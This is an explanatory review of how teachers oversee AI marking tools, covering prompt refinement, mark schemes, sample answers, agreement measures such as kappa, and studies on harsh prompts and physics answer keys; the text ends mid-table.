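# Teacher oversight of AI marking: prompts, mark schemes, formative use and the final grade

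## What does a teacher control when an AI tool marks students' work?

An AI marking tool is a program that takes a student's answer and produces a mark, written comments, or both. The idea is much older than ChatGPT. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, notes that automated essay scoring is well established in two large tests: the Graduate Record Examination, for entry to graduate school, and TOEFL, for learners of English. Specialists built those systems, usually for one kind of task. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text in response to written instructions, so a teacher can now get an essay marked by pasting it into a chat window with some criteria. According to Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*,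 AI currently enters marking most commonly through staff prompting general-purpose models directly.

Official policies that allow AI marking tend to require that the teacher stay in charge. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025), for instance, lets teachers in England use AI for marking and feedback but leaves final responsibility with them and their school or college. But "in charge" can mean many things. Teacher mediation covers everything a teacher does between the tool and the student: instructing the tool, limiting its use, reviewing its output and deciding the grade. These activities guard against different errors, so evidence that one works does not show that the others do.

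### One essay, from prompt to mark

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a trial of a system called FeedbackWriter in a large introductory economics course at an American university. One assignment asked about policies such as a tax on farmers' use of water. In one essay, a student explained how the tax would affect consumers but left out producers.

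Before that essay arrives, the teacher writes a prompt, the instructions that go to the language model along with the student's work. It gives the course, the marking scale and the sort of comments to write. She attaches the mark scheme, the written criteria for awarding marks, which American schools and most universities call a rubric. On the economics course, one criterion required students to explain that consumers and producers share the burden of the tax. She may also attach exemplars, which are sample answers with their agreed marks.

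The teacher then tests the tool on essays that already have human marks, looks at where it goes wrong, rewrites the prompt and runs it again, a process called prompt refinement. A careful tester also keeps some marked essays, called held-out work, out of this process and uses them once, at the end, because a prompt rewritten until it fits thirty particular essays may fit only those thirty. Corsi and colleagues had 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities; they used 153 to choose prompts and reported accuracy on the other 608.

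Human markers try a mark scheme on sample answers, revise it when unexpected answers turn up, compare borderline cases and audit the final scores. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) contrasts this with simple language-model graders, which often mark each answer separately, with no memory of earlier decisions. The teacher therefore has to keep the marking consistent. Testing is also the easiest step to leave out, because the tool produces marks and fluent comments whether or not she has done it.

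For each criterion, FeedbackWriter then highlights the relevant sentences in each student's essay, labels the criterion as satisfied or missing, and drafts a comment. The draft comment on the tax essay included a question about who bears the burden of the tax and a prompt to think about both sides of the market. A teaching assistant sees the highlighted sentences and the system's verdict, which she can reverse. She can adopt, edit or discard the comment. The designers deliberately left the boxes for final comments and scores empty so that nothing reaches the student until a person has filled them in.

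In the last step, the teacher decides the mark. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) proposes the same sequence for a national exam, in which people define the rubric, build the test set, approve the scoring model, monitor it and determine the final grades.

### The four safeguards

Teachers and institutions lean on four parts of this process to keep the tool in check.

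Rewriting a vague prompt should stop the tool from doing the wrong job. Without clear instructions, a language model may correct commas when the teacher wanted comments on economics, or it may give the student the answer. Lu and colleagues found both faults in a review of earlier studies. Models tended to put grammar and syntax ahead of the higher-order problems that expert markers raise, especially where nobody had spelled out the rubric.

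A detailed mark scheme with sample answers addresses a different error, where the tool marks against a general notion of a good essay instead of the course's own standard. Jisc, a UK body that supports colleges and universities with technology, ran into this problem in a year-long pilot of marking tools. It reported in *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* that vague or ambiguous criteria led to confused and unhelpful feedback.

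Restricting the tool to practice work limits the harm its errors do, though it doesn't prevent them. Formative assessment is work that teachers set to help a student improve, with no lasting grade, such as a draft, a quiz or a homework exercise. Summative assessment produces a mark that counts towards a grade or qualification. A mark ten points too low is annoying on a draft but seriously unfair on a final exam. Guidance from the Department for Education restricts AI to "low-stakes" marking such as quizzes or homework, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. Teachers who have used the tools seem to lean the same way. Those in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) valued the written comments well above the numerical scores, and were interested in AI grading as a quick first pass for a human to adjust.

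The remaining safeguard is that the teacher awards the final grade, which should stop a wrong mark from standing. Ofqual does not accept AI as a sole marker, and the awarding body City & Guilds holds assessors fully accountable for marks and feedback even when they use AI, according to its *Using AI with confidence*. However, being accountable for a mark does not make it accurate, because a teacher can sign off a wrong mark without noticing.

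Schools usually combine these safeguards. In the pilot that *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes, secondary teachers generated or refined rubrics, used the AI mainly as a formative aid and kept control of final grades. This is sensible, but if such a pilot goes well, nobody can tell which safeguard was responsible, or whether the tool would have worked well without any of them.

### What kind of tool it is

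How much a teacher can change depends on how the tool produces a mark. Williamson groups the main designs by where they use human judgement.

In the simplest systems, people write scoring rules and the computer applies them without further judgement. If the answer to a science question is "oxygen", an examiner decides in advance which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts.

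A feature-based engine measures properties of the text, sometimes more than a thousand, and combines them with a formula that its builders fitted to answers marked by humans. Human judgement enters through those marks and the choice of features. Experts can inspect the formula, and the same answer always gets the same mark. Builders can be tempted to include a feature such as length because it may improve agreement with human markers, even when the exam doesn't assess length.

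Other tools find their own patterns instead of relying on hand-picked features. Developers train a neural network on marked answers, or train an existing language model further on them. Human judgement then enters only through the marks in the training set, along with any biases the markers had. Even experts cannot readily explain why an answer got a particular mark. Such systems often need marked answers to the same question they will mark, which is an obstacle in England, where exam boards write new questions for each session and rarely try them out beforehand.

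A prompted language model needs no marked answers. Human judgement enters through the mark scheme, prompt, or both that a teacher or developer gives it. This is how marking works in a chat window, and it is where rewriting the instructions has the most scope. The model responds to the mark scheme as it does to any other text in its input, and the scheme does not become part of the model. The same essay may get a different mark the second time, though in practice the variation can be small. Corsi and colleagues had three models rescore 165 assignments five times each, with the randomness setting at zero, and the degree class stayed the same for between 87 and 99 per cent of assignments, depending on the model.

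Finally, some tools reuse a teacher's earlier comments. Graide, one of the products in the Jisc pilot, uses no large language model. It matches features of a new piece of work to work the teacher has already commented on, and recommends the comment she gave then. She then has to check that the suggestion reflects her previous judgement. With a tool like this, she controls the quality of her earlier comments rather than a marking prompt. Williamson describes related systems that match new answers to ones a human has already marked. These have done well on tasks where marks depend on the presence of specific concepts.

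### Measuring agreement

To tell whether any of this improves the AI's marks, someone has to compare them with human marks, and the conclusion can depend on the measure they choose. The example below uses five invented essays marked on the UK percentage scale, where 70 and above is a First, 60–69 an upper second, 50–59 a lower second, 40–49 a Third, and below 40 a fail.

| Essay | Human mark | AI mark | AI minus human | Human class | AI class |
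|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 56 | +11 | Third | Lower second |
| B | 55 | 58 | +3 | Lower second | Lower second |
| C | 62 | 61 | −1 | Upper second | Upper second |
| D | 68 | 64 | −4 | Upper second | Upper second |
| E | 75 | 65 | −10 | First | Upper second |

The AI ranks the essays in the same order as the human, so the rank correlation is 1, the maximum on a scale from −1 to 1. The average signed error (AI minus human, keeping the signs) is −0.2, which is close to zero. A vendor could truthfully advertise both figures.

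The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two marks ignoring direction, is (11 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5.8 marks. Two of the five degree classes are wrong, with the weakest student moving up a class and the strongest losing a First. The signed errors came to nearly zero only because generous marks for weak essays cancelled out harsh marks for strong ones. This bunching of marks towards the middle is called compression, and Corsi and colleagues found it in every model they tested.

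Researchers often also report quadratic weighted kappa, which squares each disagreement, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones, and compares the result with chance. In the example, the average squared difference is 49.4, and it would be 119.4 if the human and AI marks were paired at random. Kappa is therefore 1 − 49.4/119.4, or about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is a middling score, although the same ten numbers score perfectly on another measure.

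Meadows and Billington had already warned in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (2005) that a perfect correlation can conceal systematic differences between markers, and that positive and negative differences cancel out unless their signs are ignored. They also said that kappa is hard to interpret because its value can change with the proportion of students in each category. No measure has a universal threshold either. Under guidelines that Williamson cites, developers should justify a threshold for each assessment and each use. A study that reports a single figure, particularly a correlation, leaves out most of what a student would want to know.

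### How well human markers agree

All of these measures treat the human mark as correct, though it is often only one person's opinion. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) recounts an experiment by Newstead and Dennis in which 14 experienced psychology examiners marked the same six undergraduate scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent First, and another gave it 50, on the border between a Second and a Third.

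Larger studies use correlations to measure agreement between markers. In one study of UK psychology degrees, the correlation between first and second markers' marks ranged from 0.47 on one compulsory unit to 0.93 on another. Corsi and colleagues use that range as their human benchmark, which is reasonable for essays of this kind but may slightly overstate how closely human markers agree. Meadows and Billington also report that the two markers' marks had no significant correlation on some of the smaller optional units. In another university examination, correlations between pairs of markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 one year and from 0.13 to 0.37 the next.

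How closely markers agree depends heavily on the subject. Meadows and Billington report re-marking studies from the 1970s in which correlations were 0.98 to 1.00 for school mathematics papers but 0.73 for one A-level English paper. According to Brooks, this is because examiners can agree a precise mark scheme for short answers in advance, whereas essays require professional judgement, which varies between examiners. An AI tool's close agreement with teachers on short science answers is therefore not directly comparable to close agreement on essays.

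Some of what a study records as AI error must be human error, since a tool cannot agree closely with markers who do not agree with each other. But much of the disagreement between human markers averages out. In the psychology study, the correlation between first and second markers rose to 0.93 once the researcher averaged each student's marks across all units. One harsh marker in one unit therefore does little harm to a student's degree result. Compression is a systematic error, so it would not average out, and a student who writes First-class essays in every unit would lose marks in every unit.

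The benchmark is also a correlation, so it can only be compared with other correlations. In the five-essay example, the AI's correlation of 1 is higher than the 0.93 at the top of the psychology range, but one essay still loses its First.

### Better than what?

A study that finds AI marking works better with a teacher involved could be reporting any of three comparisons, which people often confuse.

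One kind of comparison tests a refined tool against an unrefined one, using the same model and essays but different instructions. Corsi and colleagues ran each of their three models with 27 different prompts, and the choice of prompt alone changed one model's typical error by a third of a degree class. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) compared the same model with a human-written rubric and with a rubric refined on 200 marked essays. This kind of comparison isolates the effect of the prompt or mark scheme, but it doesn't measure the effect of reviewing drafts. In the rubric study, the model rewrote the rubric, so the result is better evidence about refinement as a method than about teachers' skill at it.

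Another kind of study compares a teacher using AI with a teacher working alone. In the FeedbackWriter trial, which covered 354 students and two assignments, teaching assistants wrote comments by hand for some students and with AI suggestions for others. Students in the second group produced better revisions, by about half a standard deviation. This is good evidence for giving teaching assistants the tool, but it does not show that they improved the AI's drafts, because no group of students received the drafts unreviewed. The benefit was larger where the assistants adopted more of the AI's suggestions, which could be explained by good AI drafts at least as well as by good editing.

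Testing whether a teacher's review improves the AI's drafts requires comparing a teacher using the AI with the AI alone. Lu and colleagues mention studies in mathematics and coding where human-reviewed feedback was better than the unreviewed AI version, so review can help, but a benefit is not guaranteed. For example, a teacher working alone might be off by 8 marks on average, the AI alone by 5, and the teacher with the AI by 6. Using the AI would then make the teacher more accurate by 2 marks, but the teacher's review would make the final marks less accurate than the AI's own by 1, because the teacher overruled the AI in some cases where it was right.

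A similar pattern appears across research on people working with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, covering many tasks besides marking. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where a study had also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever was better, the person or the AI. This is a harder test than a comparison with the AI alone, because in some studies the person did better than the AI. Results varied so widely between studies that neither average predicts what would happen in a particular classroom. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that the AI helped the person, but not whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone.

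## Does rewriting the prompt make the marks and comments better?

Rewriting the prompt can make an AI tool's marks much more accurate or much less accurate, and a teacher can't reliably tell which by reading the new version. She has to run both prompts on work that already has human marks and compare the results. Researchers have done this several times for marks. Comments are harder to score, and projects in which educators shaped a feedback prompt have tended not to compare versions.

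### From first draft to final test

*Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues, 2026) uses a science question that asks young children how a falcon sees a pigeon. A complete answer has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the falcon's brain processes the image. On the scale of 0 to 4, an answer with one or two correct steps earns 2, and one with none earns 1. A teacher using an AI tool to mark this question could refine her prompt as follows.

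1. She drafts a prompt that contains the question, the mark scheme and an instruction to mark each answer.
2. She collects answers that already have human marks, puts some aside for the final test, and runs the prompt on the rest.
3. She sorts the errors by type, according to the mark the tool gave and the mark it should have given. On the falcon question, one type made up 53 per cent of the errors: the model gave 1 to answers that deserved 2.
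4. She changes one thing in the prompt, aimed at the commonest error.
5. She runs the new prompt on the same answers, including those the tool had marked correctly, and keeps the change only if the marks improve overall. Then she returns to sorting errors.
6. When she has finished, she runs the final prompt once on the answers she put aside. That result is the one to trust.

An invented fix for the falcon error might look like this:

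| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Mark this answer from 0 to 4 using the mark scheme below. | Mark this answer from 0 to 4 using the mark scheme below. If the answer gives one or two of the four steps correctly, award 2, even if the rest is vague or missing. Award 1 only if no step is correct. |

The mark scheme already implied this rule, but the model had not applied it.

Changing one instruction at a time matters because a rule that stops the tool from giving 1 too often may also push some answers that deserve 1 up to 2. If the teacher rewrites five instructions together and the average improves, she can't tell which of them helped or whether one did harm. Chu and colleagues built software that tried both fixes for single error types and combined rewrites, and the best prompt came from a single fix in 93 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence for single fixes than it seems, because the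 software could try up to four of them for every combined rewrite.

### Do refined prompts mark better than the originals?

The best evidence that refining the prompt works comes from software that does it automatically. In Chu and colleagues' system, a language model marks a batch of answers, and the software counts each type of error. The model then explains the most common types and drafts a rule for each. The software tests the candidate prompts, keeps the most promising, and repeats the process for up to six rounds.

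The team tried it on 24 marking tasks, with answers from school pupils and from teachers, and kept a fifth of the answers for the final test. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like quadratic weighted kappa but counts every disagreement equally. With only the experts' mark scheme in the prompt, kappa averaged 0.22. An earlier optimiser called GradeOpt, which lumps different errors together, raised it to 0.47, and the new system reached 0.56. That is a large gain for about two dollars of computing per task. But all three methods used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, and a stronger model may start with fewer errors to fix.

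The averages also hide some failures. On one physics criterion, the share of answers marked correctly rose from 15 to 90 per cent while kappa stayed at about zero. Almost all the answers belonged in the same category, so the tool could score well by putting nearly every answer there. A teacher who looked only at the percentage correct would overrate the new prompt.

Gains also vary between models and sets of essays. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, the software showed the model its errors on ten essays at a time and kept a rewritten rubric only if agreement improved on 100 other essays. The method helped four of the five models on one set of essays but only two of the five on another. It needed 200 marked essays, which is more than most teachers have for a new assignment.

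*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) applies the same idea to the sample answers in the prompt rather than to the instructions. Its method looks for similar answers that earned different marks, which reduced the number of answers that the tool marked one mark too high or too low.

In all of these systems, software rewrote the prompt. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, a study at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay, comes closer to what a teacher would do by hand. The researchers noticed that their first prompt was too harsh on students who had the right idea but left out a justification or used sloppy notation, so they wrote a more generous version. They ran both on about 28 exam scripts with six model set-ups. The more generous version reduced the average error in the exam total for all six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error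 fell from 12.7 points to 8.0.

With the same model, though, the correlation between the AI's totals and the human totals dropped from 0.58 to 0.34. The generous prompt brought the marks closer to the human ones on average but separated stronger students from weaker ones less well. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the marks are for. The paper also doesn't describe a final test on separate scripts, so the gain may come partly from fitting the prompt to this one exam.

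Longer or sterner instructions are not reliably better. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) tried four prompt templates on six models, and the best result from prompting alone came from the basic template with five sample answers, ahead of the detailed and strict ones. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared four prompts on university mathematics problems. For short answers, the prompt that included the instructor's own solution did best most often, ahead of one that told the model to explain its reasoning. There may be no best wording. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of science marking in which no single prompt came first on every task.

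### What happens when a teacher asks for strictness

A teacher who finds an AI marker too generous may tell it to be strict. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on two computer-science exams at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Two people had marked every script. On the computer vision exam, taken by 570 students, their totals differed by an average of 2.6 marks out of 35.

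The standard prompt described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The researchers replaced that description with three sentences. These told the model that it was "a HARSH teaching assistant", that it should award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work, and that it should "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

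The researchers ran both versions on 17 open models, which anyone can download and run. The harsh opening increased the average error of all 17 and pushed it above 8 marks out of 35 for 14 of them. The researchers treated 8 marks as the limit of acceptable error, which is lenient because it is about three times the gap between the human markers. Three models gave almost every student zero.

The researchers tested each sentence separately on three of the models to find out which sentence made the marking less accurate. The table gives each model's average error in marks out of 35. A tool that gave everyone zero would have an average error of 26.

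| Opening of the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| "Harsh" only | 9.4 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| "Harsh" and minimum score | 15.6 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| "Harsh" and no partial credit | 12.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| All three | 20.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

The word "harsh" lowered scores by less than two marks. Most of the drop came from the two sentences about withholding credit, and the ban on partial credit alone was enough to make Mistral and Llama give zeros. That ban contradicted the rest of the prompt, which set out partial marks for each task. The contradiction sometimes showed in the output. Both human markers gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question. The model's explanation listed 10 marks' worth of credit, but the score it returned was 0.

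Habibullah and colleagues leave the cause of the collapse open. If the conflicting instructions had caused it, removing the list of partial marks should have helped, but when they removed it, the error grew in all five models they tried.

On the second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh opening made ten of the models worse and seven better. With the standard prompt, 15 of the 17 models had marked that exam too high, so the harsh opening offset some of the excess. A teacher who tested the harsh prompt only on that exam, with one of the seven models that improved, would have concluded that strictness improves marking. Teachers should check the average signed error before asking for strictness, which can only help where the tool marks too high.

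The closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, were less affected by the harsh prompt. All five tested, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, stayed within the acceptable range, so a teacher using ChatGPT or Gemini is unlikely to see a class full of zeros. But GPT-5.5's average error on the vision exam still rose from 2.4 marks to 4.4, from slightly below the gap between the human markers to well above it. A teacher could easily miss a change of that size because the marks would still look plausible.

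Sometimes changing the model or its settings helps more than rewriting the prompt. With a cheap Gemini model, removing the marking guidelines from the prompt left the error at 3.3 marks. Turning on the model's reasoning mode cut the error to 2.1 marks, and using a different Gemini model with the same prompt cut it to 1.6.

### Why a few scripts can pick the wrong prompt

All of these comparisons except the Wisconsin study, which used 28 scripts, used far more scripts than a teacher is likely to try. Suppose a tool's absolute errors vary from script to script with a standard deviation of 5 marks. The uncertainty in the average error (its standard error) is 5 divided by the square root of the number of scripts, or about 1.6 marks for 10 scripts and 0.5 for 100. If prompt A has an average error of 6 marks on one set of 10 scripts and prompt B has 5 on another, the difference is very weak evidence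 that B is better, because its standard error is about 2.2 marks.

Running both prompts on the same scripts reduces this noise. Some scripts are hard to mark whatever the prompt, because the handwriting is bad or the argument is odd, and these raise both averages together. The uncertainty in the comparison then depends on how much the gap between the two prompts varies from script to script. With ten scripts, if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty in the difference falls from 2.2 marks to 1.0. This takes no extra work, so there is no good reason to compare prompts on different scripts.

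It doesn't solve the problem of trying many prompts, however. If the teacher writes ten equally good prompts and runs them all on those same ten scripts, the "best" will on average look about 1.1 marks better than the typical one, purely by luck. She will naturally keep it and believe that her rewriting worked.

In Habibullah and colleagues' study, one of the prompt variants did no better than the original prompt on the same scripts. On the first 100 students, the variant's average error was 1.25 marks and the original's was 1.23. The variant had seemed better when compared with the original's error of 1.64 on all 570 students, but the first 100 scripts were easier to mark.

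The more prompts someone tries, the more likely it is that the best one did well partly by luck. Baumartz and colleagues tested 523 prompt configurations across 15 open models on German students' answers in economics and medicine. When they replaced one human rater with the best configuration, agreement among the raters held steady or improved on 91 of 103 criteria. This is encouraging, but the best of 523 configurations may do less well on new answers, and the researchers conclude that users still need to check it against human ratings. Users can do this with student work that was not used to choose the prompt.

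### Prompts for comments

Educators have put a lot of care into prompts for comments, but there is much less evidence on whether the rewriting helped.

*Prompting Better Feedback* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that a Durham University team built to comment on the writing style of first-year physics lab reports. The team tried successive prompts on several reports and checked the accuracy, consistency and structure of the output. Early prompts included an instruction to use an "approachable yet authoritative" tone, which the team dropped when testing showed that describing the tool's role was enough to set the tone. When the tool rewrote a weak section, it repeatedly moved in material from elsewhere in the report. The team added rules about when it could reuse existing text, and they report that these largely fixed the problem. They also barred the tool from commenting on the scientific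 content because they thought it was most likely to invent things there.

These changes were sensible because each responded to an observed fault, but the evaluation measured what 15 students thought of the final product. Fourteen found the feedback valuable, but only six thought it at least as useful overall as their human assessor's. Accuracy got the lowest rating of the four qualities in the survey. Experienced assessors had checked the comments and annotated any problems before the students saw them, so the ratings reflect the assessors' work as well as the prompt.

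*Exploring the feasibility of using Generative AI to emulate teacher feedback* (Tupling, Howarth and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the exam board AQA and Imperial College London. Researchers asked English teachers at an independent school about the feedback they routinely gave, then wrote prompts to imitate it. The teachers helped to refine the prompts. For example, the prompts had the tool ask open-ended questions to stretch students' imagination, and keep descriptive writing distinct from storytelling. The researchers also gave the model a character so that it would sound like a teacher.

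About 110 Year 10 students, aged 14 and 15, then used the tool in lessons. In a survey, most found the comments helpful and easy to understand, but some found them too long or the language too sophisticated. In focus groups, teachers praised the detail, which was often more than they could provide themselves, but said that the length overwhelmed students and that the comments sometimes missed a piece's main strengths or weaknesses. So the tool still didn't sound like a teacher to everyone, although that was a central aim of the prompt.

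Both projects show that a carefully refined prompt can produce comments that students like, but neither reports running its first-draft prompt on the same work and comparing the results. A one-line prompt might have done nearly as well, or far worse, and neither survey can show which. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Feedback for Formative Assessment in Higher Education*, Li, Chen and colleagues compared AI comments and scores with those of human markers on a small sample from a web programming course at Griffith University in Australia. They had refined their prompts using two published frameworks for prompt writing. The AI and human markers agreed strongly on clear, objective criteria, but less on the depth of students' reflections. The study used the finished prompts throughout, so it doesn't show how much refining them helped either.

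A model can also fail to follow a good prompt. *Stretching AI's reach* (Lo, Wong and colleagues, 2025) examined a system at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University that gave feedback on reports of about 1,500 words. The prompt included the assignment, a nine-item rubric and an instruction to support comments with examples from the student's draft. The researchers checked all 333 comments on 37 drafts. Most were accurate, though 14 per cent were wrong, and 59 per cent contained no example.

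Many comments just repeated the rubric. One student received praise for "well-integrated evidence" in each body paragraph, in words close to the rubric's description of good work, when two of the paragraphs had no evidence. Lo and colleagues suspect that a detailed rubric encourages the model to repeat its phrases, though they didn't test a different prompt. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, from early 2024, and a current one might well follow the instruction better.

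Their method is still useful because it replaces a vague complaint about generic comments with something a teacher can count. She could take twenty drafts, count how many comments cite the student's own text and how many of those citations support the point, then change one instruction and count again on the same drafts. In the Hong Kong system, 136 of the 333 comments gave an example, but nine of those 136 comments were wrong.

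## Does giving the tool a detailed mark scheme and sample answers help?

A detailed mark scheme usually helps on questions with a definite answer, because it specifies what to look for. The evidence that it helps with essays is weaker. Sample answers can bring the tool's marks close to the teacher's usual range without making it any better at telling strong essays from weak ones. Mark schemes and sample answers can also do harm, because the tool may apply a wrong answer or badly worded rule in them to every student in the class.

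### What a mark scheme leaves out

Teachers write mark schemes for people who already know the course. On the economics course where Lu and colleagues tested FeedbackWriter, every teaching assistant had earned an A or A+ in the subject, trained for a semester in giving feedback, and met weekly with the others to agree on standards. A criterion as short as "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" could work for them because they knew what the lectures had covered. A language model has only its prompt and the economics in its training data. If the prompt gives only that criterion, the model has no reliable way to determine which concepts the lecturer taught, how much explanation "thorough" requires, or whether an unusual answer counts.

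Trained people sometimes have to guess what a mark scheme means too. While designing the tool, the researchers found that one assistant expected "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution" to include a full explanation of why it would work, but another only required the student to name one. Some of the vagueness that causes a model to make mistakes is therefore a fault in the scheme, and fixing it should help human markers as well.

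An early experiment in England shows that marking can go badly wrong when an AI tool applies a mark scheme literally. The UK government's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024) describes a two-day event in October 2023 where teachers and data scientists tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school tasks. One was marking writing by eight- and nine-year-olds against a modified primary-school mark scheme with four levels. Level 3 included using the present perfect ("He has gone out to play") instead of the simple past ("He went out to play").

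A teacher would take this to mean that the child can use the present perfect where it fits. The model treated ordinary past-tense verbs as mistakes, correcting "picked" to "have picked". It also awarded Level 3 while listing paragraphs and headings, both Level 3 requirements, as missing. Teachers at the event gave AI marking an average of 2.5 out of 5 for meeting national standards. A current model might well avoid the tense error, but the wording would still be ambiguous.

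### Rewriting the criteria

While building FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues found that clear criteria were essential, so they revised the rubrics with the course's instructors. They made five kinds of change: they added context from the course, explained technical terms, said which part of the essay a criterion applied to, specified how deep an explanation had to go, and listed acceptable alternatives. The table gives one example of each, with the revised criteria shortened.

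| Change | Original criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Course context | Discuss policy choice sets for externalities as discussed in class | List at least two policies, such as taxes on harmful activities, tradable permits or production quotas |
| Technical terms | Point out why the public good in the article has free-riders | The same, with an explanation that free-riders benefit without paying |
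| Where it applies | Identify the decision-makers in the example | In the discussion of the article, identify who failed to produce the socially ideal amount |
| Depth | Perform a thorough welfare analysis | Explain why there is deadweight loss, and say that it is large because the government bought the surplus |
| Alternatives | Explain that farmers need water to produce | Show that farmers demand water, or analyse the effect on them as consumers of water |

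The welfare criterion came from an assignment in which students could write about a price floor (a legal minimum price) for almond milk. If the floor is above the market price, farmers produce more than people want to buy, and in the assignment the government bought the excess. A welfare analysis shows who gains and who loses from such a policy, using consumer surplus (the benefit to buyers), producer surplus (the benefit to sellers) and deadweight loss (the value society loses because the market no longer produces the efficient amount).

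The teaching assistants knew that "thorough" meant all three. A model might have accepted an answer that only discussed deadweight loss, or one that mentioned it without indicating its size. The new version explicitly requires the student to explain why the loss exists and recognise that it is large.

This makes the criterion easier to apply but also changes what it tests. The new version doesn't mention consumer or producer surplus, so a student could leave them out without losing marks unless another criterion covers them. A student who argued well that the loss was small would fail the new criterion. After rewriting a criterion, the teacher needs to check that it still rewards the work she wanted to reward.

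Additions to the mark scheme can also make the tool stricter or more lenient. FeedbackWriter counts a criterion as met only when every required element is present and correct, so each added requirement makes the criterion harder to meet. Listing acceptable alternatives makes it easier to meet. A teacher who adds only requirements may make the marking harsher than she intended.

Lu and colleagues did not test the rewrites separately, so we don't know how much they helped. Assistants in both groups of the trial worked from the same detailed rubrics, and the tool never ran on the original wording. The researchers name the rubrics as one reason students revised better after AI-assisted feedback, which is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it.

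### Where more detail helps

Better evidence comes from short technical answers. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had four models mark 1,200 exam answers in which students wrote computer commands. The researchers gave each model a minimal prompt and one that included a rubric, then compared the models' marks with those of three instructors.

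The rubric improved all four models' agreement with the human marks, and it made more difference than the choice of model. Gemini 3.0 Pro with the rubric did best, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement still fell as the commands became more complex. The study is good evidence that a rubric is better than almost no guidance, but it doesn't show that a long rubric is better than a short one.

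Work that followed the 2023 event in England suggests that how the detail is selected and arranged matters more than how much there is. Faculty, an AI company working for the Department for Education, built a trial tool for the same age group. It looked for errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, linked them to the national curriculum, and drafted feedback and exercises, but it no longer awarded levels.

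According to the technical report from this UK government project, giving GPT the full text of the curriculum worked badly. The model often failed to link an error to any requirement, and the links it did make were almost always wrong or inconsistent. The developers then turned the requirements they needed into short entries, each with the type of error, the school year, a description and some examples. The entry for contractions showed "willn't" corrected to "won't". The tool worked much better with these entries, at about a seventh of the cost, even though they held far less information than the full curriculum.

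The tool correctly identified 67 per cent of the errors in 47 test sentences at first, and 92 per cent after the developers improved the entries, the rules for linking errors to them and the method of locating errors in the text. The tool wasn't awarding marks, so this doesn't show that its marking became more accurate. GPT had written the test sentences, with one error in each. On 11 full essays, which the developers made by inserting errors into corrected children's writing, the tool missed 41 per cent of the errors.

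Extra guidance did not measurably improve the comments. When the developers added passages from published advice on good feedback, the average score was 66.9 out of 100, against 67.0 without them. A prompt containing little more than the essay and a sentence about the tool's purpose scored 65.6, and the full prompt scored 66.6. This comparison, which was missing from the Durham and AQA projects, suggests that much of the work on a feedback prompt may be unnecessary. However, GPT gave most of these scores itself, so teachers might have noticed differences the scores did not capture.

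The developers never intended schools to use the tool. They recommended that official guidance come in structured formats that AI tools can process, which would save each developer from breaking up the curriculum again.

### Model answers, right and wrong

For a physics problem, the most useful detail is often the correct answer. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this on 1,151 questions from GCSE papers, A-level papers and university textbooks. Five models marked an answer to each question in three ways: with no solution to refer to, with the correct solution, and with a false one. The false solutions contained deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign or an answer ten times too large. The table gives each model's average error as a percentage of the marks available.

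| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

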